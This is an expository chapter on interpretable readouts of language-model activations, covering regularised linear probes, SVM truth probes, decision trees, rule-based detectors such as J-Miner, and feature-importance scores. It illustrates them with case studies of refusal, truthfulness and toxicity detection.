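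An L1 penalty does not always produce a list short enough for a person to read. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, an L1 logistic regression on 32,768 SAE latents kept about 1,400 of them. Also dropping latents active on fewer than 5% of the examples left 116. The selection can also change with the set of candidates. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) fits L1 readouts to between 16 and 256 preselected latents. Because the coefficients are biased and depend on how many latents are included, it ranks each latent by its median position across the fits.

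Both penalties depend on the scale of each latent. A latent whose values are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger for the same effect, which makes its L2 penalty a hundred times larger. The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for fitting linear readouts of raw activations, calculates the mean and standard deviation from the training rows alone so that no information leaks from the test set.

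Another reason logistic regression needs a penalty is that, without one, the weights grow without limit when a line separates the training data. In that case, multiplying w and b by ten keeps every prediction the same but makes every probability more extreme. In the example with four requests, this lowers the average logistic loss from 0.20 to about 0.00002, and a larger factor lowers it further.

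The strength of the penalty affects both a readout's accuracy and the direction of its weights. Gao, Zhu and colleagues fitted L2 logistic regression to six models and six datasets. At the best layer, choosing the strength on validation data gave a test accuracy 3.1 percentage points higher than using a fixed strength. For half of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, they also refitted the readouts 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the data each time. The median agreement between the weight vectors was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one, where 1 means the same direction, up to sign, and 0 means perpendicular. Taking the difference between the two class averages was even more stable on average, but 4.0 points less accurate.

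### Why separating the training data proves little

With enough features, a linear readout can fit any labels. A line can separate the corners of a triangle under all eight possible labellings, but it cannot separate the corners of a square when opposite corners share a label. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling if the points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on a single hyperplane. For 2(d + 1) such points, it can separate half of all possible labellings.

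Kazei's vectors have 2,048 numbers, and his main experiment used 784 questions. If those vectors are in general position, a linear readout could perfectly separate the refused questions from the rest, and it could fit random labels just as well. Gao, Zhu and colleagues find that labelled activations are often nearly separable in practice. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore almost no evidence that the network represents refusal.

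Accuracy on new examples is much better evidence than accuracy on the training examples. *To See or To Please* (2026) tests this on three models that process images and text. Logistic regression distinguished normal runs from runs in a "blind" condition with a cross-validated accuracy of at least 0.99 at the best layer. The same kind of readout, fitted to 1,000 of the normal runs with random labels, had an average accuracy between 0.48 and 0.49 and did not exceed 0.53 at any layer of any model.

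Classifiers trained on random labels can score above chance on held-out data. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that linear probes can score highly on random control tasks. Hewitt and Liang's probes did so by memorising words that recurred in the test set. In the image experiment, each run had its own random label, so there was nothing useful to memorise.

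### Reading truth with a margin

The best-developed SVM readouts of language models predict whether a statement is true. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that a hyperplane separates a model's activations on true and false statements. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane would then be a "truth direction". They chose a linear SVM because maximising the margin suits the search for such a hyperplane. They used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts the SVM's scores into probabilities.

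One study trained readouts, including an SVM, on a model's activations at the last token of statements on six topics, such as cities and inventors. It used the layer where the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. As a control, it also trained readouts on activations from Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about animals. The SVM's AUC on held-out statements was 0.50 with random weights, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The truth signal therefore comes from the model's training, although the control does not test whether the model uses it.

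They then trained readouts on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones ("is not"). Counting any AUC above 0.5 as success, the readouts failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of classifier made little difference in the more capable models. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds logistic regression and linear SVMs the most accurate of four kinds of truth probe. However, when Bao and colleagues applied readouts trained on plain statements to questions and answers, the SVM had the best accuracy and the most reliable probabilities.

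They also used the SVM to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Of the sampled answers, 55.3% were correct. The SVM accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of those were correct. By these figures, about four in five rejected answers were wrong, but nearly two thirds of all wrong answers passed the filter.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, dispute several assumptions behind this kind of readout. A readout with two classes has to label every statement true or false, but the model may have no information about some statements. They therefore built datasets with a third class, "neither", made of statements about invented things, such as the city of Staakess in the country of Marbate. They also argue that the signal may be strongest at a token before the last one.

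The sAwMIL readout extends an SVM designed for labelled groups of examples. Each group is a statement and its members are the tokens, only a few of which are likely to carry the signal. A first SVM finds the highest-scoring tokens in one class of statements, such as the true ones. The method labels those tokens positive if they belong to the part of the statement that determines whether it is true ("Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia"), and labels all other tokens negative. A second SVM then trains on the relabelled tokens. Three such readouts, for true, false and neither, feed a final step that outputs a probability for each class.

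Across 16 models, an ordinary SVM with the same three classes did about as well as sAwMIL when both read the last token. It did worse when it had to score every token, and it transferred less well between topics. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which they would be if there were a single truth direction. Readouts trained only on true and false statements often classified the "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence.

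The two papers set different standards for whether truth readouts generalise, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Bao and colleagues count any AUC above chance as success and test with true and false items only, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad require three classes and test models of at most about 14 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues also found the SVM's scaled scores fairly reliable as probabilities on questions and answers, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that scaling a score to between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability, because 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the readout is poor. Even a perfectly calibrated score would only give the chance that the dataset's label is "true", which may differ from the model's own confidence.

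### A weak linear readout of refusal

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fit a linear readout to refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using an SAE with 12,288 latents at layer 10. They read the latents at the marker that ends the user's turn and keep the 75 whose average strength differs by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts, of which 25 are stronger on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones.

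The readout is a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with an L2 penalty. It predicts a number, the logarithm of the probability that the reply begins "I can't". The researchers then choose the threshold on this number that best separates refusals from answers in the training data. Another language model had judged from the full replies which prompts the model refused, so the reported accuracy is fidelity:

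| Prompts | Number | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5,326 | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| Harmful, half of them refused | 3,986 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 5,000 | 68.0% | 69.6% |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because a rule that predicts refusal whenever the dataset labels a prompt harmful would do better. In the full dataset, the model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones, so on an even mix the rule would agree with the model about 81% of the time, 11 points more than the readout. Part of the problem is the readout's target, the probability of "I can't". The phrase covers about 88% of refusals, but its probability separates refusals from answers with an AUC of only 0.764. The reported values are also hard to reconcile. The thresholds are around −28, which corresponds to a probability below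 one in a trillion, but a later test in the same paper reports an average probability of 63.1% for the phrase on harmful prompts.

Most of the largest weights are negative, including those of latents that fire on harmful content. In the fit to all harmful prompts, a latent for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups has a weight of −3.14, and one for stereotypes of protected groups as inferior has −1.52. The researchers attribute this to the model often complying with such requests. They have direct evidence for the first latent, since the model refused only 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, against a baseline of 42.9%, and refused less often as the latent grew stronger. Its negative weight therefore correctly reflects a gap in the model's safety training.

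Their explanation for another latent is less convincing. The latent fires on conspiracy theories and also on harmless requests to write email subject lines, and they attribute its negative weight to the emails. But the weight is −1.90 when fit to harmful prompts alone and −1.85 when harmless prompts are included, so harmless emails can hardly be the main cause.

The largest weight, +5.12, belongs to a latent for general informational requests, although refusals are less common when this latent is strong (a correlation of −0.21). The researchers regard this weight as a correction that offsets the many negative weights. A weight's sign can therefore be the opposite of the feature's own correlation with refusal.

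A more basic cause of the negative weights may be that the regression has no intercept. SAE latents are never negative, and the readout has to produce numbers around −28. Suppose a latent has a strength of 4 on every prompt and the target is always −28. Without an intercept, the fit gives the latent a weight of about −7, though it has nothing to do with refusal. With an intercept b, the fit would set b to −28 and the weight to zero. The missing intercept pushes the weights of all 75 latents down in the same way, probably most strongly for latents that are active on many prompts. For example, on one harmful prompt that the model answered, the positive contributions add up to about 4 and the negative ones to about −35. The largest negative contribution comes from a latent for grooming and manipulation, although the prompt asked for a story about people with a genetic mutation. Refitting with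 an intercept would show which weights stay negative.

Habibi and colleagues tested stability by refitting the readout to three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts. Between 77% and 80% of the weights kept their sign from one sample to another. Since about two thirds of the weights are negative in the main fit, roughly 56% would agree by chance. The set of latents with the five largest weights was much less stable. Its overlap between two samples (shared latents divided by latents in either list) ranged from 0.25 to 0.67.

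Because the readout is wrong on about a third of prompts, it can suggest hypotheses about single features but cannot support a ranking of the features or an account of how the model decides. One such hypothesis is that the model rarely refuses prompts about religious and ethnic groups, which a researcher can check by counting refusals. Habibi and colleagues mostly agree, calling the weights a "low-capacity surrogate", but in their discussion they also make the unjustified claim that the weights encode how the model weighs features when it chooses whether to refuse.

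The readout was a step towards finding out how individual training examples change the model's refusals. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals of harmful prompts and half answers to harmless ones, the researchers simulated one training step and calculated how the 75 weights would change. They then reviewed refusal examples that seemed to push the weights the wrong way and removed 34 of them. A model fine-tuned on the remaining 166 examples responded correctly to 84.0% of 200 test prompts, compared with 79.5% after training on all 200 examples and 85.0% before any fine-tuning.

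The gain of 4.5 points is nine prompts, and the weights may have contributed little to it. All 34 removed examples were refusals, so the share of refusals in the training set fell from 50% to 40%. That change alone could make the model refuse fewer harmless requests. An automatic rule that removed 86 examples of both kinds left the share at 46% and raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their selection with removing the same number of examples at random.

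## Decision trees and short rules

A decision tree makes a prediction using yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether latent A is above zero, instead of weights. The result of each test determines which test comes next, and every path ends in a leaf that contains the prediction. The tree can therefore test different features on different requests, whereas a linear readout gives a feature the same weight on every request.

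### Growing a tree

The usual algorithm starts with all the training rows in one group. It tries every feature and every threshold, divides the group at the best one, and repeats the search within each of the two new groups. The best split is the one that leaves the groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, which scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a widely used software library, defines as the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is a class's share of the group. With two classes this becomes

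impurity = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of prompts that the model refused. The impurity is 0 if the model refused all the prompts in the group or none of them, and 0.50 if it refused half. After a split, the algorithm averages the impurities of the two groups, weighted by their size.

In an invented example, a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, so the impurity is 0.50. Latent A is active on 40 of the refused prompts and 10 of the answered ones. Among the 50 prompts where A is active, the refused share p is 0.8 and the impurity is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Among the other 50, p is 0.2 and the impurity is also 0.32. Splitting on A therefore lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.32. If no other split lowers it further, A becomes the first test. Predicting the more common outcome in each group gives the correct answer for 80 of the 100 prompts.

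The algorithm then searches within each group. Among the 50 prompts where A is active, latent B is active on 38 that the model refused and 2 that it answered. Splitting on B lowers the impurity of this group from 0.32 to 0.14, and the tree is now right for 86 prompts:

| Path | Refused | Answered | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A inactive | 10 | 40 | answers | 40 |
| A active, B inactive | 2 | 8 | answers | 8 |
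| A active, B active | 38 | 2 | refuses | 38 |

The tree can be written as three rules. If A is inactive, the model answers. If A is active and B is not, it also answers. If both are active, it refuses. Because the labels record the model's own decisions, the 86% is the tree's fidelity on the training prompts.

Even when the goal is accuracy, trees choose splits by impurity because a useful split may not correct any errors immediately. Suppose another latent divides the same 50 prompts into 30 that the model refused and 20 of which it refused half. The tree still makes 10 errors, so its accuracy is unchanged. But the impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.20, because 30 prompts are now in a group that needs no more splitting. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) notes that growing a tree one split at a time requires a strictly concave measure, such as Gini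 impurity.

If the algorithm continues until every leaf is pure, the tree memorises its training data. One remedy is to stop early by limiting the tree's depth or requiring a minimum number of prompts in each leaf. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a depth of three and at least five examples per leaf are good starting points, and every extra level doubles the number of examples needed to fill the tree.

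The other remedy is pruning, which means growing a large tree and then removing the branches that contribute least. A standard method looks for the smaller tree that minimises

error rate + α × number of leaves.

In the example, the split on B lowers the error rate from 20% to 14% and adds one leaf, so pruning keeps it if α is below 0.06. Pruning is slower than stopping early but can keep a split that seems useless by itself but makes useful splits possible below it.

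### What a tree can express

A linear readout can make exactly the same decisions as the tree above. If A and B each add 1 to the score when active and the intercept is −1.5, the score is positive only when both are active. A linear readout can also represent a simple exception, such as "refuse if A is active, unless B is", with a weight of 1 for A, a weight of −1 for B and an intercept of −0.5.

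Trees can express more when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a model refuses fictional requests only if they contain sexual content, and refuses all other requests only if they concern weapons. Consider four requests:

| Request | Model |
|---|---|
| Fiction, sexual content | refuses |
| Not fiction, weapons | refuses |
| Fiction, weapons | answers |
| Not fiction, sexual content | answers |

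Fiction, sexual content and weapons each appear once across the two refused requests and once across the two answered ones. Any linear readout therefore gives the two pairs the same total score. To separate refused from answered requests, it would have to give the refused pair a positive total and the answered pair a negative one, which is impossible. A tree can separate them with three tests, one for fiction at the root, one for sexual content on one branch and one for weapons on the other.

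A tree also sorts the prompts into groups that a researcher can read. In the earlier example, a researcher who wants to know what makes the model comply would naturally start with the eight answered prompts where A was active and B was not.

### Greedy search

The usual algorithm would probably miss the tree with three tests. Suppose fiction, sexual content and weapons each appear in half of the prompts, independently of one another. The model then refuses half of the fictional requests and half of the others, so splitting on fiction leaves the impurity at 0.50. Splitting on either weapons or sexual content lowers it to 0.375. The algorithm therefore starts with one of those and puts fiction, which determines the rule that applies, lower in the tree. It needs five tests to reproduce a rule that takes three.

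The order of the tests therefore shows which splits reduced impurity fastest, and is poor evidence of the order in which the network uses the features. The order of the tests may not affect the predictions either. In the example with A and B, a tree that tested B first would make the same decision on every prompt.

An algorithm like this is called greedy because it takes the best step available and never revisits earlier splits to improve them (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*). The alternative is to search for the best tree of a given size, but that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. With only 20 yes-or-no features and a depth of four, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees.

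Better algorithms have made the search for optimal trees practical for many tables. Van der Linden and colleagues compared greedy and optimal trees on 109 real datasets and found that the optimal ones were smaller and more accurate on average. With a fixed depth limit, the greedy algorithm still failed to find the optimal tree when given more data. Without a limit, greedy trees could match or exceed the accuracy of optimal ones but stayed larger.

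### Unstable trees

Trees can change a lot when the data change a little. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 prompts, latent C is active on 39 of the refused prompts and 10 of the answered ones, almost the same as A. Removing two refused prompts on which A was active and C was not would make C the better first split, and every test below it would be fitted to a slightly different group of prompts. A researcher who drew this second sample would report that refusal depends mainly on C.

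Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, explain that this happens when many models with different structures predict about equally well, so a small change in the data is enough to make a different one the best. Heile and colleagues developed a fast algorithm for listing nearly all the trees that come close to the best one. On a table with 5,000 rows and 472 yes-or-no columns, it found more than a million such trees with a depth of at most five. Tables of SAE latents are probably at least as prone to this, because they have thousands of columns and many latents overlap.

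Bertsimas and Digalakis measure how different two trees are by matching up their paths, and use this to pick the most stable trees from a collection. In six medical case studies, stability improved by 38% on average, with a modest 4.6% drop in predictive power. Averaging the predictions of many trees, as a random forest does, also improves stability, but hundreds of trees are too many to read, so researchers summarise a forest with importance scores. For a single tree, the simplest safeguard is to refit it on several random subsets of the prompts and see which tests recur.

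### Trees for harmful biology prompts

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues also fitted trees to SAE latents, to detect harmful prompts related to biological weapons. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, the 2024 Anthropic study that Kantamneni and colleagues criticised for its pooling.

The researchers read activations from the middle layer of an 18-layer model and, in one comparison, of Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with a million latents. Both SAEs' training data included extra biology text. They fitted their readouts to synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set labelled "human". The labels recorded whether a prompt was harmful, so the scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

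Most of the readouts were logistic regressions, with an L1 penalty for latents and an L2 penalty for raw activations. With maximum pooling, latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On the human set, reading the last token worked better than pooling, and in Sonnet raw activations did slightly better than latents. Latents had the clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

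The trees had a depth of five, chosen from several depths on validation data. They did worse than logistic regression, and they did better on latents than on raw activations. Both results make sense given how trees work. A tree of depth five contains at most 31 tests and applies at most five of them to any prompt, while logistic regression can combine every column at once. This limit matters more with raw activations, because a concept is usually spread over many entries of the vector and a test on one entry captures little of it. If a latent corresponds to a concept, a single test may be enough to detect it.

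They also show a tree of depth two that a person can read at a glance. It uses three latents, one for a dangerous subject in general and two for more specific technical topics. All its thresholds are close to zero, so each test effectively checks whether a latent fired, and binarising the latents beforehand would have changed very little. Bricken and colleagues suggest using such a tree when ease of understanding matters more than performance. However, sensible labels don't guarantee that a readout has learned the right thing. The logistic regressions in the same study relied partly on a formatting cue in the synthetic prompts.

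### Rules made of a few latents

A tree is one way to write a rule, and researchers also use trees to simplify rules or to describe parts of a network. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) uses a threshold to label each neuron true or false, then records every combination of these labels that occurs among the examples of a class. The resulting rule includes many irrelevant neurons, so a tree-learning algorithm shortens it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits trees that describe single neurons in a network that plays Othello.

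An even simpler rule labels a text positive if any latent on a short list fires. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses this to detect toxic text from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each latent, the method calculates

gap = share of toxic texts on which it fires − share of clean texts on which it fires.

A latent fires on a text if it is active at any token. The method keeps the one to ten latents with the largest gaps and classifies a text as toxic if at least one of them fires, so it has no weights to fit.

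Because the rule flags a text as toxic when any of its latents fires, adding a latent can only add detections, including false ones. If ten latents each fire on a different 2% of clean texts, the rule flags 20% of clean texts as toxic. No latent can count as evidence against toxicity, so the rule cannot make an exception for, say, a text that quotes an insult to criticise it. The rule works only if a few latents fire on most toxic texts and on very few clean ones.

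English appears to have such latents. On 1,000 held-out texts, half of them toxic, the rule's F1 was above 0.90 at each model's best layer, and using more than a very small number of latents helped little. Picking the best layer on the test texts inflates these scores, though probably only slightly, since the layer with the largest single gap in the selection data was usually the best or close to it. With a tenth of the original 4,000 texts, the method kept about 99% of its performance, averaged over 13 languages.

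Latents selected on English texts also detected toxicity in several other European languages, including Russian and French, but did much worse in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger model. The latents therefore respond to more than English swear words, though not equally across languages. Like Anthropic's trees, the rule predicts a property of the text.

### J-Miner: rules for a model's own decisions

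Gao and colleagues designed J-Miner to reproduce a model's decisions. Their main tests use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned separately for six yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam or sarcasm. They fit the rules using the fine-tuned model's predictions as labels.

The internal features come from a tool called the Jacobian lens and are not neurons or SAE latents. The lens translates an activation vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. To build it, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and estimated how, on average, a small change in the vector at each layer affects the vectors at the final layer. The lens applies this average effect to a new vector, then uses the model's own final step to turn the result into scores.

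J-Miner applies the lens to every token of the input text at each layer from 14 to 22, and reads the final layer directly. It keeps the three highest-scoring words each time and removes words that name the task or its labels, such as "toxic". Each remaining word becomes a yes-or-no variable, which is on for a text if the word is among the words kept for that text. For instance, the variable "hate" can be on for a text that never contains the word.

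The selection step uses almost the same gap as *Qwen-Scope*, but compares the two classes predicted by the model and ignores the sign. J-Miner discards variables that are on for fewer than 3% of the texts and keeps the 16 with the largest gaps. The researchers prove that the best rule using a single variable has a fidelity, averaged over the two classes, of

½ + ½ × gap.

In the example with 100 prompts, latent A is active on 80% of refused prompts and 20% of answered ones. The gap is 0.6, and the formula gives 80%, the same as the first split of the tree. Because every variable is either on or off, this ranking also avoids the bias towards large values that affects rankings by difference in average strength.

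Ranking variables one at a time could miss a good combination, so the researchers also tried every possible pair. The best pair on the fitting data agreed with the model on 82.1% of new texts on average, only slightly more than the 81.1% for the two top-ranked variables. The researchers could not run the same check for 16 variables because there are too many combinations.

J-Miner fits two kinds of rules. A Boolean rule combines up to five variables with AND, OR and NOT, and the method picks the rule that most often matches the model's answer on the fitting data. A scorecard is a logistic regression with one weight per variable. On the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "bad", "worse" and "amazing" are on. The lens reads "amazing" at the word "soooo". In the scorecard, the negative weights on "bad" and "worse" together exceed the positive weight on "amazing". The Boolean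 rule predicts a positive review only if "bad" and "worse" are both off. Both rules predict a negative review, as the model does.

The table shows the share of held-out texts on which each rule agreed with the model. The "16 words" column is a baseline scorecard that uses the same selection and fitting steps, but its variables are words that literally appear in the text:

| Task | Commoner class | 16 words | Scorecard, 1 variable | Boolean rule, up to 5 variables | Scorecard, 16 variables |
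|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| **Mean** | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% |

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. One variable is nearly enough to detect spam but almost useless for sarcasm. The 16-variable scorecard beats the Boolean rule on every task, but it has at least three times as many variables, so the comparison cannot show whether adding up evidence suits these models better than logical conditions. The Boolean rules did slightly better on two of three further tasks, all with more than two classes.

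The rules do more than detect a decision that the model has already made. On sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, scorecards built only from layer 14 agreed with the model on 83% to 89% of texts. At that layer, the lens's label at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, matched the final decision on only 55% to 60% of texts. Another readout might find the decision earlier.

### How much the rules depend on the model's internals

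The variables seem to capture more than vocabulary. On average, a variable's word appeared in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable was on. When the researchers refitted the scorecards using only the cases where the word was absent, fidelity was almost unchanged at 88.6%. It fell to 63.3% when they used only the cases where the word appeared.

But 16 words make a weak baseline. Gao and colleagues also trained a text classifier with 33 million parameters to imitate the model directly. It had no access to the model's activations when classifying a text, yet it agreed with the model on 92.8% of texts, more than the 16-variable scorecards did. A classifier can therefore match these models closely without using any internal features.

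Another experiment shows even more clearly that a rule can become better at predicting a model while its inputs become a less accurate record of what happened inside it. The researchers trained the small classifier to guess from the text which of the 16 variables were on, then applied the original scorecard to its guesses. The classifier got all 16 right on only 18.4% of texts, yet the scorecard agreed with the model on 91.1% of texts using the guesses, compared with 88.8% using the true values. Training the classifier to also imitate the model's decisions raised fidelity to 93.3% but made its guesses about the variables worse. This is probably because the classifier's mistakes tended to push the score towards the model's decision.

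Refitting the scorecards' weights to the datasets' correct labels instead of the model's predictions, while keeping the same variables, lowered fidelity by only 0.1 points. The refitted scorecards reproduced 63.7% of the model's errors, compared with 66.2% for the originals. Most of what the scorecards capture about the errors therefore comes from which variables they use, and those were still chosen using the model's predictions.

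Different kinds of variables work about equally well. On four of the tasks, the researchers compared the Jacobian lens with a simpler lens, which skips the translation step and applies the model's final step directly, and with SAE latents from an SAE trained for each task. A latent counted as on if it reached at least half of its maximum strength anywhere in the text. All three used the same selection and fitting steps:

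| Variables | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|
| Words in the text | 68.0% |
| Jacobian lens | 89.9% |
| Simpler lens | 90.8% |
| SAE latents | 91.7% |

SAE latents had the highest fidelity on three of the four tasks and the lowest of the three internal types on sentiment. The researchers prefer the Jacobian lens because its variables are easier to read. Of the 64 variables it supplied, 63 were complete English words, compared with 24 for the simpler lens, which often produced fragments or words in other scripts. Three different lists of variables explain the model's decisions about equally well, which is reassuring for anyone who wants a compact summary of its behaviour but less so for anyone who wants to know which variables it uses.

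The researchers tested whether the rules were relevant to the model by deleting words. For each text, they took the active variable with the largest contribution to the score and removed the words at which the lens had read it. If the variable counted towards "toxic", the model's own score should then move towards "not toxic". As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen words. In one toxic comment, the lens read "hate" at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the model's decision to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

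Across the six tasks, the model's score moved in the predicted direction for 60.9% of texts on average, compared with 48.5% for random deletions. The difference ranged from 7 points for sarcasm to 21 for toxicity. The test covered about 63% of the texts, excluding those with no active variable and those where the deletion would have removed at least half the words.

Gao and colleagues caution that deleting words can change several variables at once, so the test cannot isolate the causal effect of any one of them. In the toxic comment, three other variables switched off along with "hate". The control is also easy to beat, because random deletions often remove words like "the", which would matter little to any classifier. A harder test would delete equally meaningful words that the rule doesn't use.

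## How feature importance is estimated

A feature's importance score measures how much a fitted readout relies on that feature. Researchers use these scores for random forests, which are too large to read, and often for small readouts too, because a list of splits does not directly show which feature matters most.

Common methods for estimating feature importance can rank the same latents differently because they measure different things. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) point out in *xplainfi*, an article about software for importance scores, that a score can describe one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the true relation between the features and the label. If two trees fitted to different samples of prompts split on different latents, each tree has its own scores, and only an average over many such trees describes the algorithm. None of these scores measures how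 the network itself uses a latent.

### Standardised coefficients

For a linear readout, the simplest score is

importance of feature j = |wⱼ| × sⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight and sⱼ is the feature's standard deviation across the prompts. The score answers the question of how far the readout's output moves when this feature changes by a typical amount and every other feature stays the same.

Importance scores based on standard deviation can understate the effect of a latent that is usually off. Suppose one latent is active on one prompt in 100, with a strength of 10, and another is active on half the prompts, with a strength of 2. Both have a standard deviation of about 1, so if both have a weight of 1, they get about the same importance score. But when the rare latent is active, it adds 10 to the output, which may be enough to decide the outcome, while the common one adds only 2. A latent that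 triggers refusals on one rare, dangerous topic could therefore rank low.

The condition that every other feature stays the same is also a problem. Latents for weapons and for grenades tend to fire together, so one may rarely change without the other in real prompts. A feature's weight can even have the opposite sign to its correlation with refusal, as happened with the latent for general informational requests in Habibi and colleagues' readout. Verdinelli and Wasserman nevertheless regard the coefficient as a clear measure of importance in a linear model, though they acknowledge that this is debatable (*Feature Importance*, 2023).

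### Total impurity decrease

The usual score for a tree adds up what each feature's splits achieved:

importance of feature j = sum over its splits of (share of prompts reaching the split) × (impurity before − average impurity after).

Software often divides the scores by their total so that they add up to 1. The score shows how much the splits on a feature helped to sort the training prompts into refused and answered. For the tree with two splits from the example of 100 prompts, the calculation is:

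| Split | Share of prompts | Impurity before | Impurity after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

A gets two thirds of the importance and B gets one third, even though the tree's output depends on the two latents in the same way. The model refused 95% of the prompts where both latents were active and 20% of the prompts in each of the other two leaves. The difference in importance comes from the positions of the splits and from how often each latent is active.

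A simpler case isolates the effect of a feature's position in the tree. Suppose a model refuses exactly when features A and B are both active, and each is active on half the prompts, independently of the other. The model refuses a quarter of the prompts, so the impurity at the root is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the tree splits on A first, the half where A is inactive is pure and the other half has an impurity of 0.50. The average is 0.25, so A contributes 0.125. Splitting the mixed half on B lowers its impurity from 0.50 to zero, and since half the prompts reach this split, B contributes 0.25, twice as much as A. If the tree splits on B first, the importances are swapped, although the rule is symmetric and both trees make the same predictions. The two first splits are equally good, so the ranking depends on how the software breaks ties.

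A feature's score can even fall when the model comes to depend on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small trees that predict a patient's risk. The first tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and a cough, and zero for everyone else. The second adds 10 for any patient with a cough, and splits on cough first instead of fever. If each leaf holds the same number of patients and the score is calculated with squared error instead of Gini impurity, the score for cough falls from 800 to 625, while the score for fever rises from 400 to 800.

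Impurity importance also favours features with many possible splits, because they have more chances to produce one that reduces impurity by luck. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 120 rows in which none of the five features was related to the label. Random forests still gave higher impurity scores to the continuous feature and to those with many categories. In a second simulation, only a feature with two categories was informative, and impurity importance failed to identify it.

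Importance estimates can be biased when a table mixes columns with different numbers of possible thresholds. A binarised latent has only one, while a latent that is active on 150 of 200 prompts, at a different strength each time, has 150. Binarising every column removes this source of bias. The 2007 study recommends a forest algorithm that chooses features with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. The algorithm also draws the rows for each tree without replacement, because repeated rows exaggerate chance associations.

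Another weakness is that the score is computed on the training prompts. If a deep tree splits on a latent only to memorise a few odd prompts, the latent's score still rises. Measuring importance on held-out prompts avoids this.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance works for any readout. The researcher measures the readout's error on held-out prompts, shuffles one column of the table so that each prompt gets another prompt's value, and measures the error again without refitting:

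importance of feature j = error with column j shuffled − error with the table intact.

Researchers usually average the score over several shuffles because each shuffle is random. The score measures how much worse this particular readout performs when a feature no longer carries information about the prompt.

For the rule "A and B", shuffling A changes the prediction only when B is active and the new value of A differs from the old one. This happens on a quarter of the prompts, so fidelity falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling B has the same effect, and neither result depends on which latent the tree tests first.

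Importance estimates can mislead when features are correlated. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, simulated an outcome from twelve features. Four of them had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and one of those four had a coefficient of zero. That feature still had a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, because it was correlated with three features that affected the outcome. Two independent features with coefficients of −5 had correlations of only −0.36 with the outcome. In random forests, permutation importance was higher for the correlated features than for independent features with coefficients of the same size, and the importance of the feature with a coefficient of zero was also inflated.

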